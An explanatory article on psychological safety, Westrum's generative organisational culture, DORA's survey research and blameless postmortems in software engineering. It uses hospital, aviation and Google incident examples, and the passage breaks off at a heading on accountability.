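# Generative culture, blameless postmortems and psychological safety in software engineering

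## What is a generative culture, and how does it differ from psychological safety?

Psychological safety, generative culture and the blameless postmortem are ideas about how people deal with mistakes at work. Software organisations took them from research on hospitals, aviation and other risky fields. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Generative culture is the sociologist Ron Westrum's term for the culture of an organisation focused on its mission, where information reaches whoever needs it and failure leads to inquiry. A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure that examines the conditions behind people's actions without blaming individuals or teams.

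The failures here are incidents, meaning outages, data losses and other breakdowns of a running software service serious enough to need a response. Many companies used to have one department write software and another run it, and each could blame the other when it broke. DevOps is a movement to have the two groups work together and share responsibility. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's name for running large services with software engineering methods. Practitioners of both write postmortems after incidents, and how useful a postmortem is depends on what people are willing to report in it.

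Part of the reason is that a complex system seldom fails at the moment someone makes the mistake. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) separated active failures, which are slips by people at the controls, from latent failures, which are decisions whose harm stays hidden until local conditions trigger it. He drew on an analysis of 180 events at nuclear power plants, which listed 387 root causes, and estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Similarly, a software setting changed in March can be harmless until traffic surges in November, and by then the one person who remembers the change may be the best available source for diagnosing the failure.

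Westrum (2021), in *Information Flow Cultures*, tells a story of this kind about the Redstone rocket. A prototype went off course and crashed, and Wernher von Braun's analyses did not identify the cause. The team was facing a complete redesign when an engineer came forward and admitted touching a circuit with a screwdriver and drawing a spark. The circuit had seemed fine afterwards, but this had caused the crash. Von Braun sent the engineer a bottle of champagne.

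### Psychological safety

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Most later studies use this definition. The risk is that colleagues will embarrass, reject or punish someone who asks a basic question or admits an error. In a psychologically safe team, people are confident that this will not happen.

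Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, distinguished psychological safety from several related ideas. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, an online summary of her paper, explains that it differs from cohesiveness, since a close-knit group can suppress disagreement. It also doesn't mean permissiveness or constant cheerfulness. It goes beyond trust, which describes how one person regards another, because it describes the climate of a whole team.

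In the same paper, Edmondson tested the idea on 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety, which she measured with seven survey items, accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in how much the teams said they learned from their work. The figure was 35 per cent when managers from outside each team rated its learning. The lower figure is safer to quote because when the same people rate both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, their general mood can affect both answers and inflate the correlation, a problem known as common-method bias. Edmondson noted that a survey of one company at one time could not show cause and effect.

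### Why safer teams can look worse

Edmondson's work on psychological safety grew out of a result that surprised her. In the early 1990s she joined a team of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She measured teamwork in the nursing units and expected the better teams to make fewer errors.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's 1996 paper, describes a study of eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching tended to have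 more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The relationship grew slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients did not explain it.

Edmondson concluded that good units admitted more errors rather than making more. Two further findings support this. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, spent time in each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. Edmondson also split the errors by how they had come to light. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that chart review had also picked up, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Chart review depends less on people's willingness to admit mistakes, so a difference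 in candour would produce this pattern. But there were only eight units, and a gap of that size could be chance. The result for the survey's direct measure of willingness to report was also not statistically significant.

The number of errors on record equals the number people make multiplied by the share that comes to light. Suppose that in a month ward A makes 30 errors and reports 80 per cent of them, while ward B makes 60 and reports 10 per cent. Ward A then has 24 errors on record and ward B has 6. Ward A has four times as many recorded errors even though it made half as many, and nobody could tell this from the counts alone. Edmondson acknowledged that in her own data actual errors were "confounded inextricably with detected errors".

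The study is therefore evidence about reporting, and it leaves open whether candid units end up making fewer mistakes. Edmondson argued that they do in an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), because one nurse's public mistake warns the others, while a hidden one teaches only the person who made it. That mechanism is plausible, but the study of eight units could not test it. A software company that ranks its teams by how few incidents they file may be placing teams that hide incidents above teams that report them.

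### Westrum's three cultures

Westrum came to the subject through accidents rather than teamwork surveys. In *Generative Organization*, Westrum (2022) recalls that one starting point was a sabbatical in Edinburgh, where he read aviation psychology journals and learned that airliners had crashed because captains would not listen to their co-pilots. Someone in the cockpit already had the knowledge that could have saved the aircraft. He began to ask how well an organisation uses the information it already has, and in 1988 he proposed a typology based on the answer. The version that software people know dates from 2004, when he presented it to medical readers.

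Westrum argues that leaders show what they care about by what they reward, punish and pay for. Staff learn to focus on the same things and handle information accordingly. In a pathological culture, leaders care most about personal power, and people use information as a weapon or a bargaining chip, withholding it or doling it out. In a bureaucratic culture, leaders care most about rules and departmental territory, and information travels through the standard channels even when they are too slow. Westrum's example is 11 September 2001, when New York's police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse and did not get word to the firefighters inside. In a generative culture, leaders care most about the mission, so people send information to whoever needs it, by a back channel if necessary.

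DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reproduces Westrum's comparison of the three types. DORA, or DevOps Research and Assessment, is the research programme, part of Google since 2018, behind the annual State of DevOps surveys, and it later turned the comparison into a short questionnaire. With labels added for the rows, it runs as follows:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
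| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Risks shared |
| Bridging between groups | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure leads to | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented |

Westrum contrasts the "justice" in the middle column with inquiry, so the word is less favourable than it sounds. A bureaucratic organisation settles who was at fault and treats them fairly, but it may stop there and leave the underlying problem in place. A culture can have many rules without being bureaucratic in his sense. *Accelerate*, the 2018 book that brought the typology to a wide software audience, describes the bureaucratic type as one where following the rules matters more than achieving the mission. *Westrum’s Organizational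 Model in Technology Organizations* (IT Revolution, 2021), adapted from the book's chapter on culture, cites first-hand experience of generative teams in the US federal government and of startups that were "clearly pathological".

According to Westrum, culture affects what people do with information through three conditions: alignment, awareness and empowerment. Alignment concerns whether people work for the mission, their department or a patron. Awareness means knowing enough of the larger picture to see why a detail matters. The technicians who improvised a change to a measuring rod for the Hubble Space Telescope lacked it and did not know they were causing a problem that would cost billions of dollars. Empowerment is the sense that speaking or acting will do some good, and Westrum thinks people without it stop looking for problems. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia believed that nothing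 could save a damaged orbiter, so they made little effort to get photographs of the damage. In *Getting information flow*, written for a Canadian transport safety meeting, Westrum (2016) argued that staff will report faint signals only if they feel aligned with management, have or can get the knowledge to judge whether something is wrong, and feel empowered to speak up.

### Six responses to a sign of trouble

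The typology is easiest to apply when someone notices a problem. Westrum listed six ways an organisation may respond, and an invented case shows how they differ. An engineer at a payroll company tries to restore a customer's deleted records and finds that the nightly backup has been writing empty files for five months. No alarm has gone off because the job has ended with a success message every night. She tells her manager.

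1. Suppression: the manager tells her to keep quiet, deletes the ticket and gives her a poor review at the end of the quarter.
2. Encapsulation: she keeps her standing, but the database group disputes the finding. The logs show 150 successful runs, so she must have looked in the wrong folder, and the ticket goes no further.
3. Public relations: the company lets the news out in a soothing form. Customers get a note about planned improvements to backups, which leaves out the five months.
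4. Local fix: someone repairs the script that night, checks that the next file has data in it, and goes to bed.
5. Global fix: someone asks where else the script runs. Forty other databases use it and eleven of them have empty backups too, so the team repairs them all and warns every group that has copied the script.
6. Inquiry: the company asks how its backups could fail for five months without anyone knowing. It turns out that the alarm checks whether the job finished and ignores whether it wrote anything, that nobody has ever practised a restore, and that the group that wrote the script broke up in a reorganisation and left it without an owner. The company changes all three.

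Reason, working from the 1988 version, grouped the responses into three pairs called denial, repair and reform. Westrum associates suppression with pathological organisations and the last two responses with generative ones, which leaves the middle three to bureaucracies. A local fix is fine at two in the morning, and both of the later responses include one, but it is a problem if the work ends there or the finding isn't shared. According to Westrum, the report on the crash of an ATR-42 airliner in Italy left out an instability that the manufacturer knew about. In October 1994, an ATR-72 had the same problem and crashed at Roselawn, Indiana.

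### A safe team in a pathological company

Psychological safety concerns what people expect to happen to them if they speak, while Westrum's typology concerns what happens to the message afterwards. In a 2021 talk, Westrum described psychological safety as one feature of a generative flow of information and cited Google's study of its own teams in support. But psychological safety doesn't guarantee that flow, because information can stall even where nobody is afraid.

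One of his own cases shows this. In 1992 American fighter aircraft and Army helicopters had a near miss over Iraq. Men from the two services talked about it one night in a bar they shared, apparently without reluctance, but nobody reported it because it was not clear whose job that was. Two years later, in the same region, fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters and 26 people died. Edmondson and a colleague, Anita Tucker, found a more routine version of the problem when they studied nurses in nine hospitals. The nurses met obstacles such as missing supplies about once an hour and worked around 93 per cent of them without telling anyone who could remove the cause. Lack of time and a habit of coping alone explain this better than fear does.

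An organization can also have an open reporting channel that people don't dare to use. Staff in all eight of Edmondson's units could send confidential reports to the same investigators, but people in some units were afraid to. A nurse in one of the stricter units told her interviewer that an error had left her feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Suppose the payroll engineer works in a team of eight who trust one another, at a company where the vice-president for infrastructure uses bad news against rivals. She tells her colleagues about the empty backups at once, nobody sneers, and they repair the script by lunchtime. But their manager, to protect them, doesn't tell senior management, so the eleven other databases still have no backups. The company has made only a local fix, even though the team has complete psychological safety, because the team's beliefs about itself can't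 get the warning to the rest of the company.

Such a team can still do good work. At the furniture company, a team that stained parts kept losing members to other jobs, yet its people still thanked one another for pointing out drips on a finished piece. Edmondson studied seven teams closely and concluded that strong learners could overcome limited support from the organisation. Westrum is less optimistic about how long this lasts. He calls the isolated generative unit a "Cinderella", which the groups around it mock and attack politically. His example is China Lake, the naval laboratory in the Mojave Desert that developed the Sidewinder missile. The Navy had told the laboratory to test guided missiles, not develop them. By Westrum's account, the engineers developed the missile illegally, succeeded, and were hated by everybody else for it. He also asked whether a healthy organisation repairs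 a pathological unit or becomes pathological itself, but left the question open.

The two ideas also differ in the size of group they describe. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that her finding was "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but a trait of small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, which varied from ward to ward within one hospital. Westrum writes about organisations and units almost interchangeably. A company with hundreds of software teams may therefore have no single culture to classify.

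### How good is the evidence for the typology?

Westrum supports his typology mostly with case histories. In 1999 Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts learned that its pathologists had misread some prostate biopsies. It audited 279 of them and found 20 wrong, announced a review of some 6,000 more, reported itself to the state and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. The hospital said it lost no business. Westrum contrasts this with Canada's blood authorities in the early 1980s, who muted doubts about HIV and hepatitis in the blood supply while contaminated products continued to reach patients. This evidence is weakened by hindsight, because Westrum already knew how each case ended when he classified the organisation and could easily call it generative because it had behaved well.

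Westrum himself asked whether his typology did more than put new labels on events that people already understood. He wrote in 2004 that systematic tests were rare. His best evidence was Edmondson's hospital study, in which units with open managers had up to ten times as many reported errors as the others. She had not set out to test his typology, and because some errors get fixed without anyone reporting them, he called her numbers "suggestive, not definitive". The differences were also between units in the same two hospitals, so they fit a theory of wards better than a theory of organisations. A later study by Edmondson and colleagues found that cardiac surgery teams with a freer flow of information were more successful at adopting a new technique, which supports the link to innovation but provides little evidence about safety.

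Westrum claimed only a statistical relationship between culture and performance. Good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, which may not include safety. Some organisations do well without being generative because they have a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader. Westrum had little evidence about patients' survival, the most important outcome in a hospital. A 1986 study had suggested that cooperation in intensive care units lowered mortality, but a follow-up failed to confirm it. He remarked that if culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect.

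## How did DORA measure culture, and what did it find?

Westrum's typology had undergone little systematic testing when software researchers adopted it. *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compares people's survey answers about culture with their answers about how well they delivered software. Forsgren has a doctorate in management information systems, and Humble and Kim had both worked in software companies and written books about software delivery. In late 2013 the three began working with Puppet, a software company that already ran the State of DevOps survey. Their book covers the surveys from 2014 to 2017.

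### Turning culture into a score

The three looked for an account of culture that researchers had already defined clearly, that a survey could capture, and that was likely to predict performance in software. According to IT Revolution, they started from the work of Edgar Schein, who divided organisational culture into three levels: assumptions that people hardly notice, values that they can discuss, and visible things such as mission statements and rituals. They decided to measure values and chose Westrum's typology, which also let them test whether a generative culture went with better results. It should, if people who trust one another and pass on information find problems sooner and reverse bad decisions more easily.

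They reduced the typology to six statements. A respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is the culture score. Here are the statements in paraphrase, with invented answers from members of two teams:

| Statement | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| People actively look for information | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody punishes those who bring bad news | 2 | 5 |
| People share responsibilities | 6 | 5 |
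| The team encourages and rewards work across functions | 6 | 5 |
| People treat failures mainly as chances to improve the system | 6 | 6 |
| People welcome new ideas | 6 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5.33** | **5.33** |

The scores are identical, although the person in team A thinks that messengers get punished. DORA justifies averaging by saying that the statements measure a latent construct, which researchers can't observe directly and so measure with several related questions. If answers to the six statements usually rise and fall together, team A's pattern is rare and averaging does little harm in a study of thousands of people. But a manager looking at team A alone should care more about the 2 for the statement on messengers than about the average of 5.33.

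The messenger statement is also weaker than Westrum's description of generative organisations, which train messengers. It covers only whether messengers are punished, so someone whose warnings are ignored in a ticket queue could truthfully rate it 7.

DORA describes the questions as "highly valid and reliable statistically". Its analysts check whether the answers to related questions move together and whether the resulting score relates to other scores as theory would suggest. These checks are useful, but they compare answers only with other answers, not with events such as what happened to the last person who reported a problem.

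Five of the six statements in DORA's published guidance begin with "On my team", so they apply Westrum's idea to the team instead of the organisation. The payroll engineer with trusting colleagues and a hostile vice-president could give her team 7s and her company 2s. DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2023 list the same six statements under the heading "In my organization", so she would have rated her company that year. About a fifth of the 2023 respondents worked for organisations with at least 10,000 employees, and few of them could have known how most of their colleagues treated bad news.

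### Measuring software delivery

*Accelerate* defines software delivery performance by four measures:

- **Deployment frequency** is how often an organisation puts new code into production, meaning the live version that people use.
- **Lead time for changes** is the time between a developer committing code to the shared codebase and that code running in production.
- **Change failure rate** is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need a repair, such as a reversal or an urgent patch.
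- **Time to restore service** is how long it generally takes to recover from an incident.

The first two measure speed and the last two measure stability. Respondents choose from broad bands, such as "between one day and one week", because few people know the exact figures.

In 2017 the high performers deployed 46 times as often as the low performers, and their lead times were 440 times faster. They also recovered 170 times faster, and their changes failed a fifth as often. An algorithm had sorted respondents into these groups using the same four measures, so the large gaps are unsurprising. The fast teams were also the stable ones, which is more interesting because many managers had assumed that they had to choose between speed and stability. In 2016, however, the medium performers reported a higher change failure rate than the low performers.

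DORA has since revised the measures. In 2023 it limited the recovery question to failures caused by a software change, which excludes events such as an earthquake at a data centre. By 2025 it had added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to an incident. DORA asks separately about operational performance, meaning how often a service is slow, unavailable or wrong. A team can release changes quickly and safely and still run a service that fails for other reasons.

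### What the surveys found

*Accelerate* draws on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Forsgren and colleagues found that a more generative culture was associated with better software delivery and organisational performance, and with greater job satisfaction. The book's diagrams show these relationships as arrows that indicate direction but not size. The book reports that high performers were twice as likely as low performers to exceed their goals for profitability, market share and productivity, but that figure compares organisations by software delivery, not culture.

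In 2019 DORA found that a culture of psychological safety predicted software delivery performance, organisational performance and productivity. Its summary gives no effect size. DORA's *Survey Questions* for that year list 13 statements about culture in place of Westrum's six. Several are close to Edmondson's idea, such as whether the team holds a mistake against the person who made it. Others are about clear roles or whether the respondent can depend on the team for high-quality results. The last is nearly a question about performance, so part of any correlation between these answers and performance comes from the wording.

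DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) found that teams with a generative culture had 30 per cent higher organisational performance. Nearly 3,000 people answered the survey in 2023. The report's figure of 36,000 professionals is the total for all the years of the research, up from 33,000 in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022).

The 30 per cent is the gap between two predicted scores for organisational performance, not a sum of money. Respondents rated how well their organisation had met its goals over the past year, on items such as profitability, customer satisfaction and market share, and DORA converted the answers to a score from 0 to 10. Its analysts then used a statistical model to predict the score for two imaginary respondents who differ only in how they rate their culture. One rates it a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) above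 the average, and the other a standard deviation below.

The average performance score was 6.3, so a gap of 30 per cent is roughly the difference between 5.5 and 7.1. If DORA had left the scores on a scale from 1 to 7, the same answers would have produced a gap of about 23 per cent, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The comparison also includes few pathological workplaces. The average culture score was 7.3 out of 10 and three-quarters of respondents scored 6.1 or more, so the "low" culture was probably middling. Announcing the results for Google in *2023 State of DevOps Report*, DeBellis and Harvey (2023) said people on generative teams felt included and felt they belonged, but none of the six statements covers inclusion or belonging.

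The same report lists "substantial" increases in software delivery and operational performance for generative culture, and a substantial decrease in burnout. DORA also measured knowledge sharing separately, covering problems such as waiting for answers and being unable to get ideas across the organisation, which is close to what Westrum means by information flow. Better knowledge sharing went with substantially better delivery and operational performance, as his theory would suggest, but with slightly worse organisational performance.

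DORA has since concentrated on AI. Its 2024 data suggested that greater use of AI went with slower and less stable software delivery. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which used responses from nearly 5,000 people, AI use went with faster delivery but still with more instability. The report calls AI an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and dysfunctions, and attributes its value partly to the "cultural environment". The report's main results are not about generative culture, though that attribution sounds like an argument for it. It sorts teams into seven profiles using measures such as burnout, friction and team performance, but not Westrum's score. Kim's foreword calls for a culture of learning and cites Booking.com, where developers who learned to give their coding assistants better instructions submitted up to 30 per cent more code changes.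 This is evidence for training, but it reveals little about how the company treats bad news.

Generative culture remains in DORA Core, the list of findings that DORA considers well established. DORA describes its test for inclusion as subjective and "ultimately guided by intuition". The 30 per cent figure comes from a year when respondents rated AI's importance to their tasks at an average of 3.3 out of 10. By 2025, 95 per cent of respondents relied on AI, so the size of the relationship may have changed.

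### What "predicts" means

*Accelerate* says that culture predicts performance, meaning that the two were related in the way existing theory said they would be. Forsgren and colleagues started with a hypothesis from that theory, asked about culture and performance in one survey, and tested the relationship with regression, an approach they call inferential predictive analysis. They didn't measure culture first and performance later, as the word "predicts" might suggest. Starting from a theory gives some protection against coincidences, which are easy to find by searching a large dataset for anything that correlates.

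In the book's methods chapter, the authors say they did no causal analysis and did not forecast future events, because they lacked the data for either. Yet they also tell readers to feel free to read the book's arrows as "drives", "affects" or "impacts". An early reader's endorsement, printed at the front, praises the book for "proving not just correlation but a causal link".

The distinction matters most for the book's second claim about culture, which is that working practices can change it. The book cites John Shook, who worked to change the culture of teams at a car plant in Fremont, California, where the US Lean manufacturing movement began. Shook concluded that changing a culture starts with what people do, not how they think. Forsgren and colleagues found a matching association in software, where teams that used Lean management and continuous delivery (keeping software ready to release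 at any time) reported more generative cultures.

This is plausible because a team that releases a small change every day can often reverse a bad one in minutes, so people risk less by admitting to it than they would after a release containing six months of work. But the 2023 report reverses cause and effect, listing continuous delivery among the practices that a generative culture improves. DORA's explanation is that culture and continuous delivery produce each other.

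That may well be right, but a survey taken at one time can't show it. If teams with automated releases report friendlier cultures, automation may have made people less afraid, or an open team may have found it easier to agree on automating. A well-run company with plenty of money may have both. Or success may come first, since a team whose releases go well has few failures to blame on anyone. All four explanations would produce the same correlation. Analysts can adjust for things they asked about, such as company size, but not for which change came first. Repeating the survey every year doesn't solve this, because each year's respondents are a different, though probably overlapping, group. Shook did see a culture before and after a change in practices, but his account covers only one plant, and he took part in the change.

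### How far to trust the answers

Some of the doubts appear in a foreword to *Accelerate* itself, by Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the consultancy ThoughtWorks and a colleague of Humble's. Fowler recommends the book but points out that its surveys "capture subjective perceptions". He also wonders how well the respondents represent the industry, and says he would have more confidence if other teams confirmed the results by different methods. The software engineer Keunwoo Lee is harsher. In *A review of Accelerate*, he questions the book's claim to have scientifically validated a set of practices, and finds its statistical language sloppy enough to raise doubts about the methods behind it. He still considers most of the high-level recommendations fine.

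Common-method bias is the most serious problem, because the same person rates the culture and says whether the organisation met its goals. An engineer who has just had a bonus may rate both her colleagues and the company's market share generously, even if she knows little about the market share. If mood accounted for a third of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores would have a correlation of 0.33. In Edmondson's furniture study, psychological safety explained little more than half as much once outside managers rated the teams' learning, which gives some idea of how large the bias could be. DORA's other results are also consistent with this bias. In 2023 a focus on users was associated with 40 per cent higher organisational performance and flexible infrastructure with 30 per cent, as would happen if contented people tended to agree with any favourable statement.

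The bias should have less effect on the link between culture and software delivery. People generally know whether their team releases software daily or monthly, and their mood is unlikely to change their answer. The finding about delivery is therefore more believable than the 30 per cent figure for organisational performance, although it still relies on people's opinions of their culture.

Sampling is another problem. For *Accelerate*, the researchers sent invitations through their mailing lists and social media, aimed especially at people who knew about DevOps, and asked readers to pass them on. This method, called snowball sampling, is a practical way to reach a group that has no membership list, but it favours enthusiasts, some of whom will have read in earlier reports that good culture leads to good performance. By 2023 DORA was also recruiting through panels to reach people its own channels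 missed. Neither method produces a random sample, so the book's assurance that its findings "will apply to the teams in your organization too" is too strong.

Outsiders can't check much of this because DORA publishes its questions and methods but keeps the raw data private to protect respondents. With the data, another researcher could test whether the messenger statement predicts anything by itself, or whether the results stay the same without the most contented respondents. DORA also acknowledges that some findings change from year to year and that it can't always tell whether the industry has changed or only the sample.

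In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues accept that scepticism about surveys is valid, but say that much of it comes from experience of badly written surveys and propaganda polls. In a conference talk, Humble and Forsgren asked who had seen bad data in their log files, and nearly every hand went up. Their remedy for bad survey data is the latent construct, which is measured with several questions so that a single confusing one does less harm. This helps with misunderstandings, but not with common-method bias. A respondent's good mood raises all six culture answers together, which makes the questions look more consistent than they are.

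Forsgren and Kersten argue in *DevOps Metrics* that organisations need both surveys and data from their software tools. Tools record the time of each deployment to the second, but they miss work that people do outside them and measure culture poorly. Staff turnover, for example, reveals a problem only after someone has left. Forsgren and Kersten concede that if management has made honesty unsafe, "any survey responses will be suspect", but they argue that tool data would be equally suspect, and perhaps more so, because one person with access can falsify it, while distorting a survey takes dozens of people.

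Frightened people, unlike saboteurs, don't need to coordinate to skew the results, because each of them can separately decide to give a safe answer. The risk is smaller in DORA's own research, where the answers go to outsiders, than when a company gives the six statements to its own staff. Some of Edmondson's nurses were afraid to use even a confidential channel. At the payroll company, employees who expect the vice-president to see the results may well give the messenger statement a 7.

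## What makes a postmortem blameless, and who is still accountable?

Someone who fears punishment can give a self-protective answer to an investigator as easily as on a survey. Blameless postmortems are meant to prevent this by removing the threat of punishment. The people involved may still owe their colleagues an explanation and a fix, so they can be accountable even when the review is blameless.

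### Why punishment hides the cause

The idea came to software from accident research. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that an organisation can eliminate human error by removing the people who make mistakes. A manager who believes this responds to an outage by firing someone, taking away their access to the live system or sending them on a course. Dekker thinks the manager should find out why what the person did made sense to them at the time. He has also written about just culture, an approach that tries to balance learning from errors with accountability for them.

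John Allspaw, later chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, brought both ideas to software engineers in a 2012 post on the company's engineering blog. In the post, which he has since republished as Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, he described punishment as part of a cycle:

1. An engineer does something that contributes to an incident.
2. Managers punish, shame or retrain the engineer.
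3. Engineers trust managers less.
4. To protect themselves, engineers stop giving details of what they did and saw.
5. Managers lose track of how people really do the work, and engineers learn less about hidden faults.
6. Errors become more likely, and the next one starts the cycle again.

Suppose an engineer deletes a live database because its window looks just like the test database's. If the company fires him, the next person to make the same mistake may report only that some data has disappeared. The windows will go on looking the same, because the people who know about the problem have a reason to keep quiet.

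Edmondson's hospital study gives some support to the claim that punishment leads to silence, but it couldn't show that silence leads to more errors. Allspaw's list also counts retraining as punishment, which is too sweeping because some people do need to learn how a tool works.

Allspaw argued that blame relies on deterrence, which can't prevent a mistake that nobody sees coming. He quoted the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who held that accidents happen when people believe that a bad outcome is impossible, that it is unrelated to what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is worth the risk. Deterrence can't do much in the first two cases, but it might help in the third, because someone who knowingly takes a risk can also weigh the penalty.

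In a blameless postmortem, according to Allspaw, engineers should be able to give a detailed account of five things without fear:

- what they did, and when
- what effects they saw
- what they expected to happen
- what they had assumed
- how they understood the sequence of events at the time

These details turn what safety researchers call a "first story" into a "second story". In a first story, human error causes the failure, and the remedy is to tell people to be more careful. In a second story, the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. The first story of the deleted database is that the engineer was careless. The second might be that the instructions told him to open both windows, nothing distinguished them, and he had done the job safely forty times before.

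### How Google and Etsy run a review

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, cites Allspaw's post and turns the norm into a procedure. Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where it says people treat every mistake as a chance to strengthen the system, though that doesn't match what some nurses in Edmondson's study described.

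Google's teams decide in advance which events need a postmortem. Common triggers are downtime that users notice, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer, slow recovery, and monitoring failure. Anyone with a stake in the service can also request one. Without agreed triggers, a request for a postmortem could look like an accusation.

People who write a blameless postmortem assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. They record the incident, its impact, what people did about it, its causes and the follow-up work. Google's *Example Postmortem* does this for an imaginary Shakespeare search service, which goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. Users rush to search for a word that appears in the sonnet but nowhere else in Shakespeare's work, and each failed search ties up resources that the software never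 releases.

Senior engineers check whether the analysis of causes in the draft postmortem is deep enough and whether the fixes have the right priority. The team then shares the postmortem widely and files it where others can find it. Some groups at Google hold reading clubs for old postmortems, and new engineers act out past incidents in an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune.

Google also rewards people in public. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that he had tested thoroughly but that had still taken down a critical service. He had reversed it at once, so the outage lasted only four minutes. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands, including Google's founders. The bonuses were for a quick recovery. It is harder to reward someone for admitting a mistake that destroyed a rocket, as von Braun did with champagne.

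Etsy put more of its effort into the meeting, using a method described in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016). A facilitator who wasn't involved in the incident first talks privately to the people whom others would usually blame. The group then spends 35 to 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting going through the timeline. The facilitator asks "how" instead of "why", because "why" tends to produce defensive explanations. If someone says that a decision was obvious, the facilitator asks whether it was obvious to everyone else. People hold their ideas for fixes until the timeline is complete, and a small group chooses among those ideas about two working days later.

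Google and Etsy disagree about what a review is for. Google considers a postmortem without action items ineffective. Allspaw and colleagues at Etsy say the goal is to learn, and that a good debriefing may produce no fixes. They worry that people under pressure to do something will add another graph to a crowded dashboard, or make the system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail.

Most of the industry seems to share Google's view. J. Paul Reed, who studies and advises on incident reviews, reported in ACM Queue that 91 per cent of survey respondents saw recording fixes as the core purpose of these meetings. He also watched twelve engineers at one company for three months and found a practice closer to Etsy's, in which they used incident reports to correct their understanding of how systems and teams fitted together. One incident revealed that a customer support team in another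 state was handling many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers. Teams could also decide against a fix and accept occasional small outages. Accepting outages is reasonable when they are short and cheap, but less so when a fault can wipe thousands of machines.

### One outage, two postmortems

Google's later *Site Reliability Workbook* also has a chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, and its case study is a fault of that kind at Google. The company keeps some machines in other companies' data centres, where they relay traffic and store copies of content. When it retires a rack of them, automated software wipes the disks. Once, the wipe succeeded but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty. The software treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased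 the disks of every such machine in the world. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, and few users noticed anything during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

The workbook compares a deliberately poor postmortem with the one that Google's engineers actually wrote:

| | Poor version | Actual version |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Blank, with technical terms left unexplained | A glossary for readers outside the team |
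| Impact | Gives only the duration | Gives duration, traffic levels and other measurements, with links to the data |
| Cause | A short paragraph that holds one engineer solely responsible and mentions "careless ignorance" | A detailed account of the gaps in the system's design |
| What went badly | Blames the whole team and names two members | Blames no person or team |
| Fixes | "Make humans less error-prone"; vague verbs such as "improve"; equal priorities; few owners | Each has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check |
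| Timing | Four months after the incident | Less than a week after it ended |

One of the actual fixes was an alert that goes off when more than a set percentage of machines disappears. Engineers can test whether that alert works, but not whether people have become less error-prone.

Only some of the poor version's faults concern blame. Without the names and insults, it would still be late, vague and nearly useless, so a company can write blameless postmortems and learn little from them. Polite wording also gives limited protection. In another of Google's examples, the blameless version refers to Sandy, an engineer who missed a training session, as "the on-caller", but everyone who knows the rota can still identify her.

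Three years later a similar incident took some of the machines out of service. Google credits the earlier fixes with making it much smaller.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a postmortem for a far larger audience after users complained of poor answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The postmortem was prompt by Google's criteria. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported fixes for all the causes on 12 September, and it published the postmortem five days later. It attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs and admitted that they had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

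Anthropic also gave more technical detail than usual, which Willison welcomed in *Anthropic*. The company denied that it ever lowers quality when demand is high. A public postmortem can both inform customers and defend the company, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the engineers could speak freely. According to the software vendor Gaugr, Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, about three bugs affecting its coding tools, again after weeks of complaints. Google advises teams to investigate more deeply when failures resemble earlier ones, and these incidents are alike in how long users complained before the company explained the problem.

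### Who is still accountable?

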